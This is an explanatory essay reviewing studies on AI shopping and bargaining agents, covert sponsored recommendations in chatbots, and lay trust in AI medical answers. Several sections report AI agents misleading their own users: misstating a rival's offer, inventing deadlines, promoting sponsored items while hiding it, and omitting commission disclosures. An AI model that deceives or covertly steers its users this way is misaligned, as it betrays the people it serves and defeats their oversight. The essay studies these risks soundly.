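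A model that won't lie to a customer may still mislead them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had LLM agents haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In some trials, only one side knew the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. A judge model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. GPT-5.5 scored between 1.1 and 1.3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0. The less-informed agents still got the better deals. But agents that the researchers trained to maximize profit became stronger bargainers and less honest, which is a reason to expect less honesty from a model that a company has trained to sell.

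Neither study repeated Erlei's game, in which an expert only chooses a treatment and a price, and so can cheat without saying anything false. A model that would never invent a refund policy might still choose the cheap treatment for a big problem, particularly if it treats the market as a game whose rules allow it.

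## People who did not notice that a weaker AI agent had negotiated for them

Erlei's buyers knew that an AI expert could profit at their expense, and many stayed away. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain for her has less reason to be wary, because the agent is supposed to be on her side. But she may be unable to tell whether it bargained well. Anthropic tested this on its own staff by secretly giving some of them a weaker agent.

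### Four markets for the same goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office traded goods, such as a snowboard and a broken folding bicycle, through AI agents. Each volunteer had a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the volunteers.

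Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know that the models differed or which market's deals would be carried out. After they had answered a survey, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus ones, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent. Agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

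### What the weaker agent cost

Anthropic estimated these differences between the two models:

| Measure | Result with Opus, compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | .057 |
| Price of an item that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | .011 |
| Price when selling, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | .030 |
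| Price when buying, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with the deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | .378 |

Participants averaged between five and six deals per market, so two fewer was a large drop. The price differences also matter because half of all items sold for $12 or less. In the most striking case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it for $38, on behalf of the same seller and to the same buyer.

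When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap probably overstates how much more a buyer pays with a weaker agent, because the two averages cover different goods. For the same goods, the estimated difference is $2.45, as shown in the table.

Owners could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through agents. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

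### What the owners noticed

Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all of them and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

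Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* states more strongly that they "had no idea they were losing out".

The evidence for this is weak. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even if three quarters of all such people would prefer it, about one in four samples of this size would include fewer than 20 who did. The satisfaction ratings are similarly imprecise and are compatible with an advantage for Opus of up to about 0.7 points.

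The fairness ratings may hide complaints, even though they look more conclusive because they are almost identical. If low numbers meant the deal was unfair to the seller and high numbers meant it was unfair to the buyer, ratings from sellers and buyers who felt cheated would have averaged around 4.

Participants may also have noticed the difference without caring. They were colleagues swapping things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and one had told Claude that seeming nice mattered more than haggling. A person could reasonably prefer a bundle with a book she wanted to one with an extra $10. More deals aren't always better either, since one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

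### Why $38 looked like a normal price

Second-hand goods have no fixed price. The owner of the broken bicycle could compare the result with the lowest price she would accept, but that would only rule out a terrible deal, not show her what a better agent would have got. A sensible person might sell the bicycle for $38 or for $65, and a lab-grown ruby that Opus sold for $65 was sold by Haiku for $35. Honest and competent sellers could end up with any of these prices, so the lower ones look like legitimate variation.

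Seeing the other markets was of limited help to owners because the price gap between the models varied a lot from item to item. Opus sold the same item for $3.64 more than Haiku on average, but the significance test implies a standard deviation of about $9. If the gaps followed a bell curve, Haiku got the better price for roughly one item in three. An owner would have needed to compare about 25 items sold by both models to distinguish the average gap from this variation. Anthropic had 44 such items from the whole office, but each owner had only a handful of deals.

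Participants therefore had good reason to miss the difference in prices, even if they cared about it. Missing a difference of two deals is harder to explain, because they could count the deals. Perhaps they did count them and attributed the difference to luck, since nobody had told them that the agents differed.

A follow-up study could test whether participants failed to notice the weaker agent or didn't care, by paying them to guess which of their bundles it had negotiated. The study could also show half of them what similar goods usually sell for. If that half guessed better, not knowing the normal price range would be part of the explanation. If both groups guessed well but still ranked the bundles about equally, indifference would be the better explanation.

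### An agent that favours the other side

The lower prices in Project Deal came from weaker bargaining, and nobody lied to an owner about a deal. Some agents invented harmless details about themselves (one claimed to have been busy moving into a new home), and Anthropic concealed which model each person had. But deception would require an agent to mislead its owner in pursuit of some goal, such as helping the buyer.

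The owner of the bicycle would have seen the same $38 whether the agent was bad at haggling or gave the buyer a discount on purpose, perhaps because the buyer's company had paid for the favour. A deceptive agent could therefore pass for a weak one, and it could also avoid suspicion by keeping every price within the normal range.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial that comes closer to this situation. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that they had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The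 analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

Few of these people seem to have been aware of how much the agent influenced them. More than three quarters repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, according to Turner, but only 15% mentioned the AI in any explanation. About half of those surveyed felt that the final recommendation was more their own idea than the agent's.

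This result complicates the idea that people are vulnerable because they don't know the normal range. The analysts were professionals and probably recognized that both options were acceptable, but that knowledge couldn't protect them from an agent that chose which acceptable option to recommend. To detect such a bias, a person would have to look for a pattern across many decisions. The trial contained no such pattern, because the coin flips didn't consistently favour anyone. Since both options were reasonable, the analysts made no mistake by following the agent, and they might have resisted a recommendation that was clearly bad.

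### What owners gain by watching

In Project Deal, the agents' owners couldn't intervene, and Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way in the real world. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied what changes when a user stays involved. It covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven bargaining games. In some, the agent worked alone from a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult the user and needed the user's approval for the final deal. An LLM simulated the users, so the results don't show how closely real people would watch.

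| How the user took part | Change in the user's payout, compared with no user |
|---|---|
| Answered the agent throughout | +13.7% |
| Answered at the start, then left it to the agent | +7.0% |
| Only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |

The power to refuse a deal therefore did not help users who contributed no information or opinions of their own. The benefit also depended on the game. It averaged about 36% in a simple game of buying and selling one item and 26% in a game of splitting $100, but only 1.4% when the two sides haggled over a used car. Two games in which they divided several kinds of goods showed no clear benefit.

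The users could not see what the agents said to each other, and some agents exploited this or at least made mistakes that their users couldn't catch. In 14.3% of games, an agent misinformed or pressured its own user. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52, when the offer was $48. Another gave its user two minutes to object to a deal, although the game had no time limit. Pan and colleagues used another LLM to identify this behaviour, and some of it may not be deception, since an agent can get a number wrong without aiming to mislead anyone.

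This behaviour was unrelated to how much the user earned, so a user who judged her agent only by its results could not have known that it was misinforming her. Asking her to approve the final deal wouldn't help much if she had to rely on the agent's account of the offers.

Access to the agent's actual work might help more, but watching takes effort. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang and Chen, 2025) studied how agents that operate websites handle "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. The agents often failed to recognize these designs, and sometimes continued the task even when they did. Human supervision helped the agents avoid more of them, but it was mentally demanding and narrowed the supervisors' attention.

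Many people say they prefer to keep control. In an Omnisend survey reported by Practical Ecommerce, 56.4% of respondents said they always or usually double-check AI recommendations before buying, and only about 8% of American respondents were fully comfortable letting AI complete a purchase. People may check less than they say they do. The price of a new phone is also easier to check than that of a broken bicycle, because other shops sell the same phone.

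In a bargaining experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people preferred an AI adviser to an agent that acted for them, even though the agent would have earned them more. The paper mainly attributes this to a wish to stay in control, but the researchers had also deliberately withheld from participants how good the AI was. People who can't judge an agent may therefore hold back from using it, as Mercier's view would predict. The paper suggests giving users time to veto an agent's actions, or showing them what would have happened otherwise. Project Deal's participants saw what would have happened in three other markets, but this didn't clearly help them. They might have learned more if Anthropic had told them which model produced each result.

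According to Fortune (2026), a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Such a record could later expose an agent that reported a $48 offer as $52. It would be much less useful to the owner of the bicycle, because an accurate record of a $38 sale would not show that another agent could have got $65. She could learn more by having a second agent, from a different company, seek offers before she accepted the first one.

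## Paid recommendations in chatbot answers

The owner of the broken bicycle could not tell whether the agent was weak or disloyal, because a normal price was consistent with either. Someone who asks a chatbot what to buy has a similar problem if a company has paid to influence the answer. The more a chatbot's unpaid recommendations vary, the harder it is to spot a paid one.

### A different list nearly every time

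Rand Fishkin of the market research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which tracks brands in AI answers, measured this variation in November and December 2025. About 600 volunteers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search the same 12 requests for recommendations, on things like chef's knives, science fiction novels and cancer hospitals. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the study collected 2,961 answers, with 60 to 100 for each request on each system. ChatGPT and Google's AI produced the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. Claude repeated a list slightly more often. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that some answers named two or three options and others ten or more.

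The lists showed some consistency. In some categories, such as hospitals, certain names appeared in 60% to 90% of answers. The researchers also asked 142 people to write their own request for headphone recommendations for a relative who travels. Few of the requests looked alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. Lists varied less in small markets than in large ones.

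Volunteers used their own accounts and settings, so some of the variation may come from personalization. Gumshoe.ai sells tools for tracking brands, so it benefits if appearance rates turn out to be meaningful, although Fishkin says he expected such tracking to be pointless. The study didn't measure the quality of the recommendations, so it can't show how much of the variation is legitimate. But many headphones are decent, so a shopper who is recommended Sony one day and Bose the next has no reason to think anything is wrong.

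### One answer or two hundred

Suppose a brand of headphones appears in 60% of a chatbot's answers when nobody pays, and a secret payment would raise that to 75%. A shopper who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a payment asks once and sees the brand. The likelihood ratio is 75/60, or 1.25, so her estimate should rise from 10% to about 12%. If the brand is missing, it should fall to about 6%. Real shoppers don't know either rate, but even a shopper who knows both learns almost nothing from one answer.

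An auditor with the same starting suspicion asks 200 times and finds the brand in 150 answers. Each of those 150 answers multiplies the odds of payment by 1.25, and each of the other 50 multiplies them by 25/40, or 0.625. Together they multiply the odds by about 21,000, so the auditor can be more than 99.9% sure of the payment. With only 20 answers, 15 of them naming the brand, the auditor could be only 23% sure.

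This auditor knew that the honest rate was 60%. A real auditor would need a second batch of answers for comparison, perhaps from before the chatbot carried advertising. If the brand appeared in 120 of 200 earlier answers and 150 of 200 later ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a thousand comparisons. The increase might still have an honest cause, such as a good new product from the brand or an update to the chatbot's model. Comparing a plan that carries ads with one that doesn't, on the same day, would rule out a new product as the cause, though the two plans may use different models.

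Counting brand names also fails to detect when a chatbot lists the same brands as before but describes one more favorably. Several experiments have tested how well such favorable descriptions work.

### Steering people towards a book

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat with a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels with similar prices and ratings, then say which they would buy. The assistant had been instructed to favour one novel by playing up its strengths and down its weaknesses, but not to lie. The researchers estimate that 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had favoured that one.

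The researchers paid participants a bonus for correctly saying whether the assistant had tried to influence them. 
Still, 39% said it hadn't, although they had read beforehand that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Of those who noticed, 96% knew which novel the assistant had favoured, so few of them can have been guessing. It swayed them too, though perhaps somewhat less. But nobody had to spend any money, and someone with no preference between two Murakami novels loses little by following a suggestion.

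In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American readers pick a book from a real catalogue of 5,495 e-books. The readers expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

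| How the system treated sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

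The last column shows, on average, what percentage of the books a participant named as promoted really were promoted. People who noticed no bias count as zero. Random choice would have produced 20% in the middle column, so listing sponsored books first made little difference, but promotion by the chatbot made a very large one. When the chatbot promoted books with no label and no instruction to hide the promotion, only 22% of participants reported any bias.

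The models seldom invented facts. They wrote warmly and at length about sponsored books, and gave the others caveats or short, flat descriptions. Disparaging the alternatives predicted success better than praising the sponsored book did, but the models chose when to use each tactic, so the link may not be causal. An honest bookseller might also warn a customer that a novel starts slowly. A reader could recognize the chatbot's warning as selective only by knowing how often an unpaid chatbot gives one.

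An auditor could detect the promotion by comparing the lengths of book descriptions. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, whereas there was almost no difference without that instruction. When it hid its intentions, the difference shrank to 29 words, but it also sold fewer sponsored books. This trade-off seems similar to the one in Clara's example, where a dishonest garage could keep its quote low enough that checking it wasn't worthwhile, but then earned less from each customer.

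The researchers asked participants not to look the books up online, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would check the recommendations. Participants could decline the book and take a dollar instead, and most did, at about the same rate in every group. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, which suggests that the steering did them little harm, though the stakes would be higher with a mortgage or a medicine.

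### Advertisements that passed for suggestions

Neither experiment asked participants what they thought a normal recommendation looked like. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) come closer to an answer in *GenAI Advertising*. They built a copy of ChatGPT that could weave advertisements into its replies, and 179 Americans used it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads and some saw ads labelled "Sponsored".

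In the groups that received ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Another "felt like it was just giving suggestions". These participants seem to have treated the brands as part of an ordinary answer, much as Clara partly explained away her high quote. Some people took the advertising links for references, and those using GPT-4o rated it more credible with unlabelled ads than without any. This is the most direct evidence so far that people mistake paid content for legitimate variation, but it rests on comments from a study with only about 30 people in each group.

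One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise and reported that it said no. This check failed because the participant had no source other than the chatbot they were checking.

The label didn't help much either. About half of the people shown the label said they hadn't noticed it, and only four clicked on it. Several instead told the chatbot to stop advertising. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone bought anything, but the labelled version of the GPT-4o chatbot got lower ratings than the unlabelled one, so disclosure apparently made some people more wary.

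Salvi and colleagues made disclosure harder to miss by adding a warning at the start and a label beside each promoted book. Even so, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2%. The drop was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, and the researchers recruited the two groups in different weeks. Many people therefore follow a labelled recommendation, but the result doesn't show that labels have no effect.

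People may also have good reasons to follow a paid recommendation. A sponsored book isn't necessarily bad, and a reader who knows about the payment and still likes the sound of the book hasn't been fooled about the sponsorship. She could still be wrong about the alternatives if the chatbot has undersold them, because only the promoted book is labeled and the misleading descriptions are of the others.

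Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Of those who saw the disclosure, 79% recalled it. Labelling the chatbot as an AI system gave people little new information, since 98% of those who saw no label already knew it was one. Salvi's participants also received a warning about promotion, so the wording, timing or conversation topic may explain the different results.

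### What companies promise and the law requires

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. More expensive plans and those for businesses and schools had no ads. The company promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations, and it repeated these promises when it extended the pilot to more countries. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, published by the advertising industry body NAI, includes screenshots from May 2026. One shows a Volkswagen ad below ChatGPT's answer, labeled as sponsored.

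According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google put ads into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in May 2025 and extended the ads to eleven more countries by that December. Tang and colleagues noted that Microsoft's Copilot was already using people's chat histories to personalize ads in 2024. Anthropic has presented Claude as free of ads, but the consultancy Forrester doubts this will last, noting in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his mind about advertising.

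A ChatGPT user cannot confirm that ads don't influence the answers, but the audit described above could test this by comparing answers from the Free plan with answers from an ad-free plan. Finding no difference would be evidence that ads don't affect the brands and wording the auditor measured, but ads could still affect other parts of the answers.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that the commission considers a seemingly objective ranking deceptive if it depends on undisclosed payments. A chatbot that recommends a product without disclosing that the product's maker paid for the recommendation would seem to fall under that rule. But in 2024, Werner and colleagues thought regulators still had to clarify how the rules apply to chatbots, as the commission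 had done for search engines in a 2002 letter. A bill from Senator Edward Markey would go further and ban chatbot advertising to minors.

The position in the European Union was no clearer when Werner and colleagues wrote. The Digital Services Act regulates advertising on online platforms, but it was uncertain whether chatbots count. The AI Act prohibits manipulative AI systems that use "subliminal techniques", but makes an exception for advertising. (The exception covers ordinary commercial practices that are otherwise lawful, so it is not a licence to deceive.)

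A model may not disclose that a recommendation is paid for, even where the law clearly requires it. Wu and colleagues had 23 models act as a booking company's assistant and suggested, without insisting, that they favour airlines that paid the company commission. Eighteen of the models recommended, more than half the time, a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. In another test, the customer asked for a flight with an airline that had no such deal. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they did not mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. They never misstated a flight's price, duration or stops, and most seldom left out the price. Customers could therefore compare the flights, but could not take an undisclosed commission into account.

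A company can have separate software place and label ads, as OpenAI says it does, instead of relying on the model. This doesn't rule out paid influence on the answers themselves. Software can detect advertising text inserted into answers, but *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that there is no comparable evidence that it can detect subtler influence, such as the way an answer frames a choice. To detect that influence, a regulator would probably need to see the company's instructions to the model as well as the model's answers.

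### The case for advertising

A clearly labelled ad that makes no false claims isn't deception in the sense used here, because the reader knows who is trying to sell her something. It can even be useful, and a few of Tang's participants thought it reasonable for a grocery shop's chatbot to mention what the shop sells. Advertising also funds access for people who can't or won't pay. OpenAI says its ads are meant to widen access to its more powerful features. When the ads started, users could avoid them by buying a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

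Who benefits overall is less clear. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), some users of the plans with the most ads are better off than if the company sold only subscriptions, while users of ad-free plans and plans with fewer ads are worse off. A survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) suggested that they would tolerate ads that were relevant, responsible and clearly disclosed, but the sample is too small to represent users in general.

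The e-book experiment supports the kind of advertising OpenAI describes. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of participants chose one, not far above chance. The large effect came from the chatbot's own persuasion, so an ad in a box below an independent answer should be much less worrying. Unfortunately, this also means advertisers might pay more to influence the answer. Some of the researchers behind the ChatGPT copy warn in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) that personalized ads within replies are "just a step away".

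### Can an assistant be wary on its user's behalf?

A shopper could ask an assistant to read reviews and sales pitches for her. The assistant would then need to take the writers' motives into account, as people did when they discounted credit card advice from someone earning a referral bonus. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs do this.

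In simple settings, language models did take an adviser's motives into account. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a game in which they estimated a number and then saw another player's figure, either as deliberate advice or as an answer they had secretly observed. Like people, they gave the advice less weight. In the credit card scenario and two similar ones, researchers asked language models how much they trusted each adviser, how attractive each bonus was and how good the recommended option seemed. The researchers then used Oktar's rational model to predict the rating of the option from the ratings of trust and bonus. For four leading language models of the time, its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at between .79 and .91.

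Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse, with correlations of about .7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and .33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well when someone recommended a product to it directly (.79). But when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation, as a shopping assistant must, its ratings no longer followed the adviser's motives (−.14).

The researchers then gave three models transcripts of 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The highest correlation in any version of this test was .19, and several were close to zero. The models did somewhat better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details distracted them. Adding a sentence telling them to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to .31 at most.

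These low figures show that a model's opinion of a product didn't follow from its own opinions of the channel and the deal. They don't prove that the models were gullible, because a model may have relied on something else in the transcript, such as how much the presenter seemed to know, and nobody checked whether the products were good. All of the models are also old by now. Still, an assistant that discounts a biased friend's advice in a two-line story may not do the same with the long, charming advertisements that shoppers mostly see.

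Being wary of outsiders also doesn't help users if the assistant's own operator wants the sale. In the flight experiment, the researchers tried telling the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

Asking a chatbot for facts may work better than asking it for loyalty. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment with twelve models and added requests ordinary users could make, such as a short one for a table. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A table puts the two prices side by side, so the customer can compare them without knowing anything about the assistant's motives. It would protect her less when she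 is shopping for headphones or novels, because the assistant also decides which products go into the table.

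## Medical answers judged by people without medical training

A patient who gets two different medical answers often can't tell which is better, or whether both are fine. Competent doctors differ over which tests to order, how bad a result must be before it needs treatment, and which treatment to try first. An unexpected answer may therefore be a mistake, or it may only reflect a doctor's different habits. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, points out that lay users have little independent basis for checking a recommendation, so they depend more on what the system suggests.

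### How much doctors differ

*Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* reports that a quarter of the emergency clinicians it covers admitted 36.3% or fewer of their patients to hospital, and another quarter admitted 48% or more. Some of the gap may come from differences in how ill the patients were. A clinician who admitted many patients with one complaint didn't necessarily admit many with another, so knowing that her doctor was generally cautious would tell a patient little about her own case.

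*The Hidden Influences* defines medical practice variation as differences in care between clinicians or regions that patients' needs and preferences don't explain. Much of this variation is not legitimate, because some patients get too much care and others too little. *Interpractice variability in antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory tract infections* cites a British study in which practices gave antibiotics to between 0% and 97% of adults with sore throats, though practices that saw only a few such patients may account for the extremes. Even a patient who knew this range could not tell from it how often doctors should prescribe antibiotics.

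### Lay readers and GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as accurate and the rest as inaccurate. The researchers then picked 30 accurate GPT-3 answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 answers by doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 people each, in which every participant judged ten answers.

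In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 people who didn't know the source imagined themselves as the patient and rated the answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
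|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The accurate AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' on validity and trust, while the inaccurate ones did about as well as the doctors'. The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance. People were fairly willing to look for more information, but they were about equally willing whether the answer was accurate or inaccurate, and they had no way of choosing which answers to check.

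The label "inaccurate" is loose, because an answer could receive it if three of the four physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, even if none said no. The physicians also knew that an AI system had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the lay people who accepted an "inaccurate" answer may therefore have been right to accept it. The doctors' answers were also harder to understand, and one about taping fingers was full of typing errors, so people may have rated them lower because of the writing.

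In the third experiment, participants read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the inaccurate ones, so people may have noticed some difference in quality after all.

GPT-3 is obsolete, but people still accept some bad medical answers. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, about 15 short chatbot answers, five of them deliberately bad. For each bad answer, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that it was accurate. The least convincing was advice to ignore heartburn because "heartburn is never dangerous", and the most convincing was that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration.

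That contrast fits the idea that people miss errors when they don't know the normal range. Most people know enough to distrust "never", but eye strain does cause headaches, and few people know which visual symptoms it can't explain. However, five bad answers are too few to establish this, and no clinician had checked which answers were bad. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment that also fits this idea, since how intuitive the advice was mattered more than whether it came from a nurse or an AI system.

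### Where a good answer gets lost

A patient can also end up with the wrong answer even when the model can give the right one. In an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked on medical scenarios. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given a prepared description. The figure was below 34.5% when people described the problem in their own words.

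A person may leave out a symptom because she doesn't know that it matters, and the model may not ask about it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* mostly blames the model, which had the knowledge to ask but no training objective that rewarded asking. Other evidence suggests that models often fail to ask. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), an AI grader judged that in about 45% of 500 answers, OpenAI's o3 had failed to seek information it needed.

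Users can also receive the right information and not benefit from it. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians read ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, and the rest answered the question as the patient had asked it. For example, a patient planning a dangerous diet might get a brief warning followed by a guide to monitoring her progress. *ReLay* (2026) notes that lay readers can misunderstand advice that experts consider accurate.

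The Oxford study provides little evidence about whether people notice false answers, because nobody deceived the participants and the models mostly had the knowledge they needed. It does suggest that a benchmark could also test whether patients can tell an answer based on half the facts from one based on all of them. A doctor knows what a complete account of chest pain contains, but a patient may not. The models in the study are old, and one that asked better questions could close part of the gap.

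### Doctors and lay people with the same kind of bad advice

If people accept bad medical answers because they lack a benchmark, people with medical training should reject more of the bad answers without rejecting more of the good ones. If they are just more cautious, they should reject more of both.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 lay people photographs of moles and asked whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's suggestion, which was right for ten and wrong for two. When the suggestion came with an explanation written by an LLM, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. The study also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph,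 and wrong suggestions barely affected them.

Xu told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma and gave as a reason that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone who has examined hundreds of harmless moles knows roughly how lopsided they can be, but a person without that experience will probably take the remark as evidence of cancer.

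The comparison between the two groups is less convincing than it sounds, though.

| | Lay people | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Correct with the AI | 75.8% | about 33% |
| Correct if they had always copied the AI | 83.3% | about 80% |

The doctors diagnosed so few of the photographs correctly on their own that bad advice could hardly make them do worse. They also disregarded much of the correct advice. The AI named the right diagnosis about 80% of the time, but only about 60% of the doctors' lists included it, even though each doctor could list three possible diagnoses. Their response to the advice looks like general caution at least as much as skill in spotting errors.

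Xu and colleagues knew that the two tasks weren't comparable, so they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, which is again what we would expect from general caution. The share of "deferential" participants was also about 7 percentage points higher among the students. But participants counted as deferential if all their correct answers were on photographs that the AI also got right, so a student who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the two or three photographs it got wrong would be included.

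Radiologists provide better evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The two groups started at about the same level, so experience partly protected them from bad advice. But even the very experienced radiologists, who surely knew what a normal mammogram looks like, lost nearly half of their accuracy.

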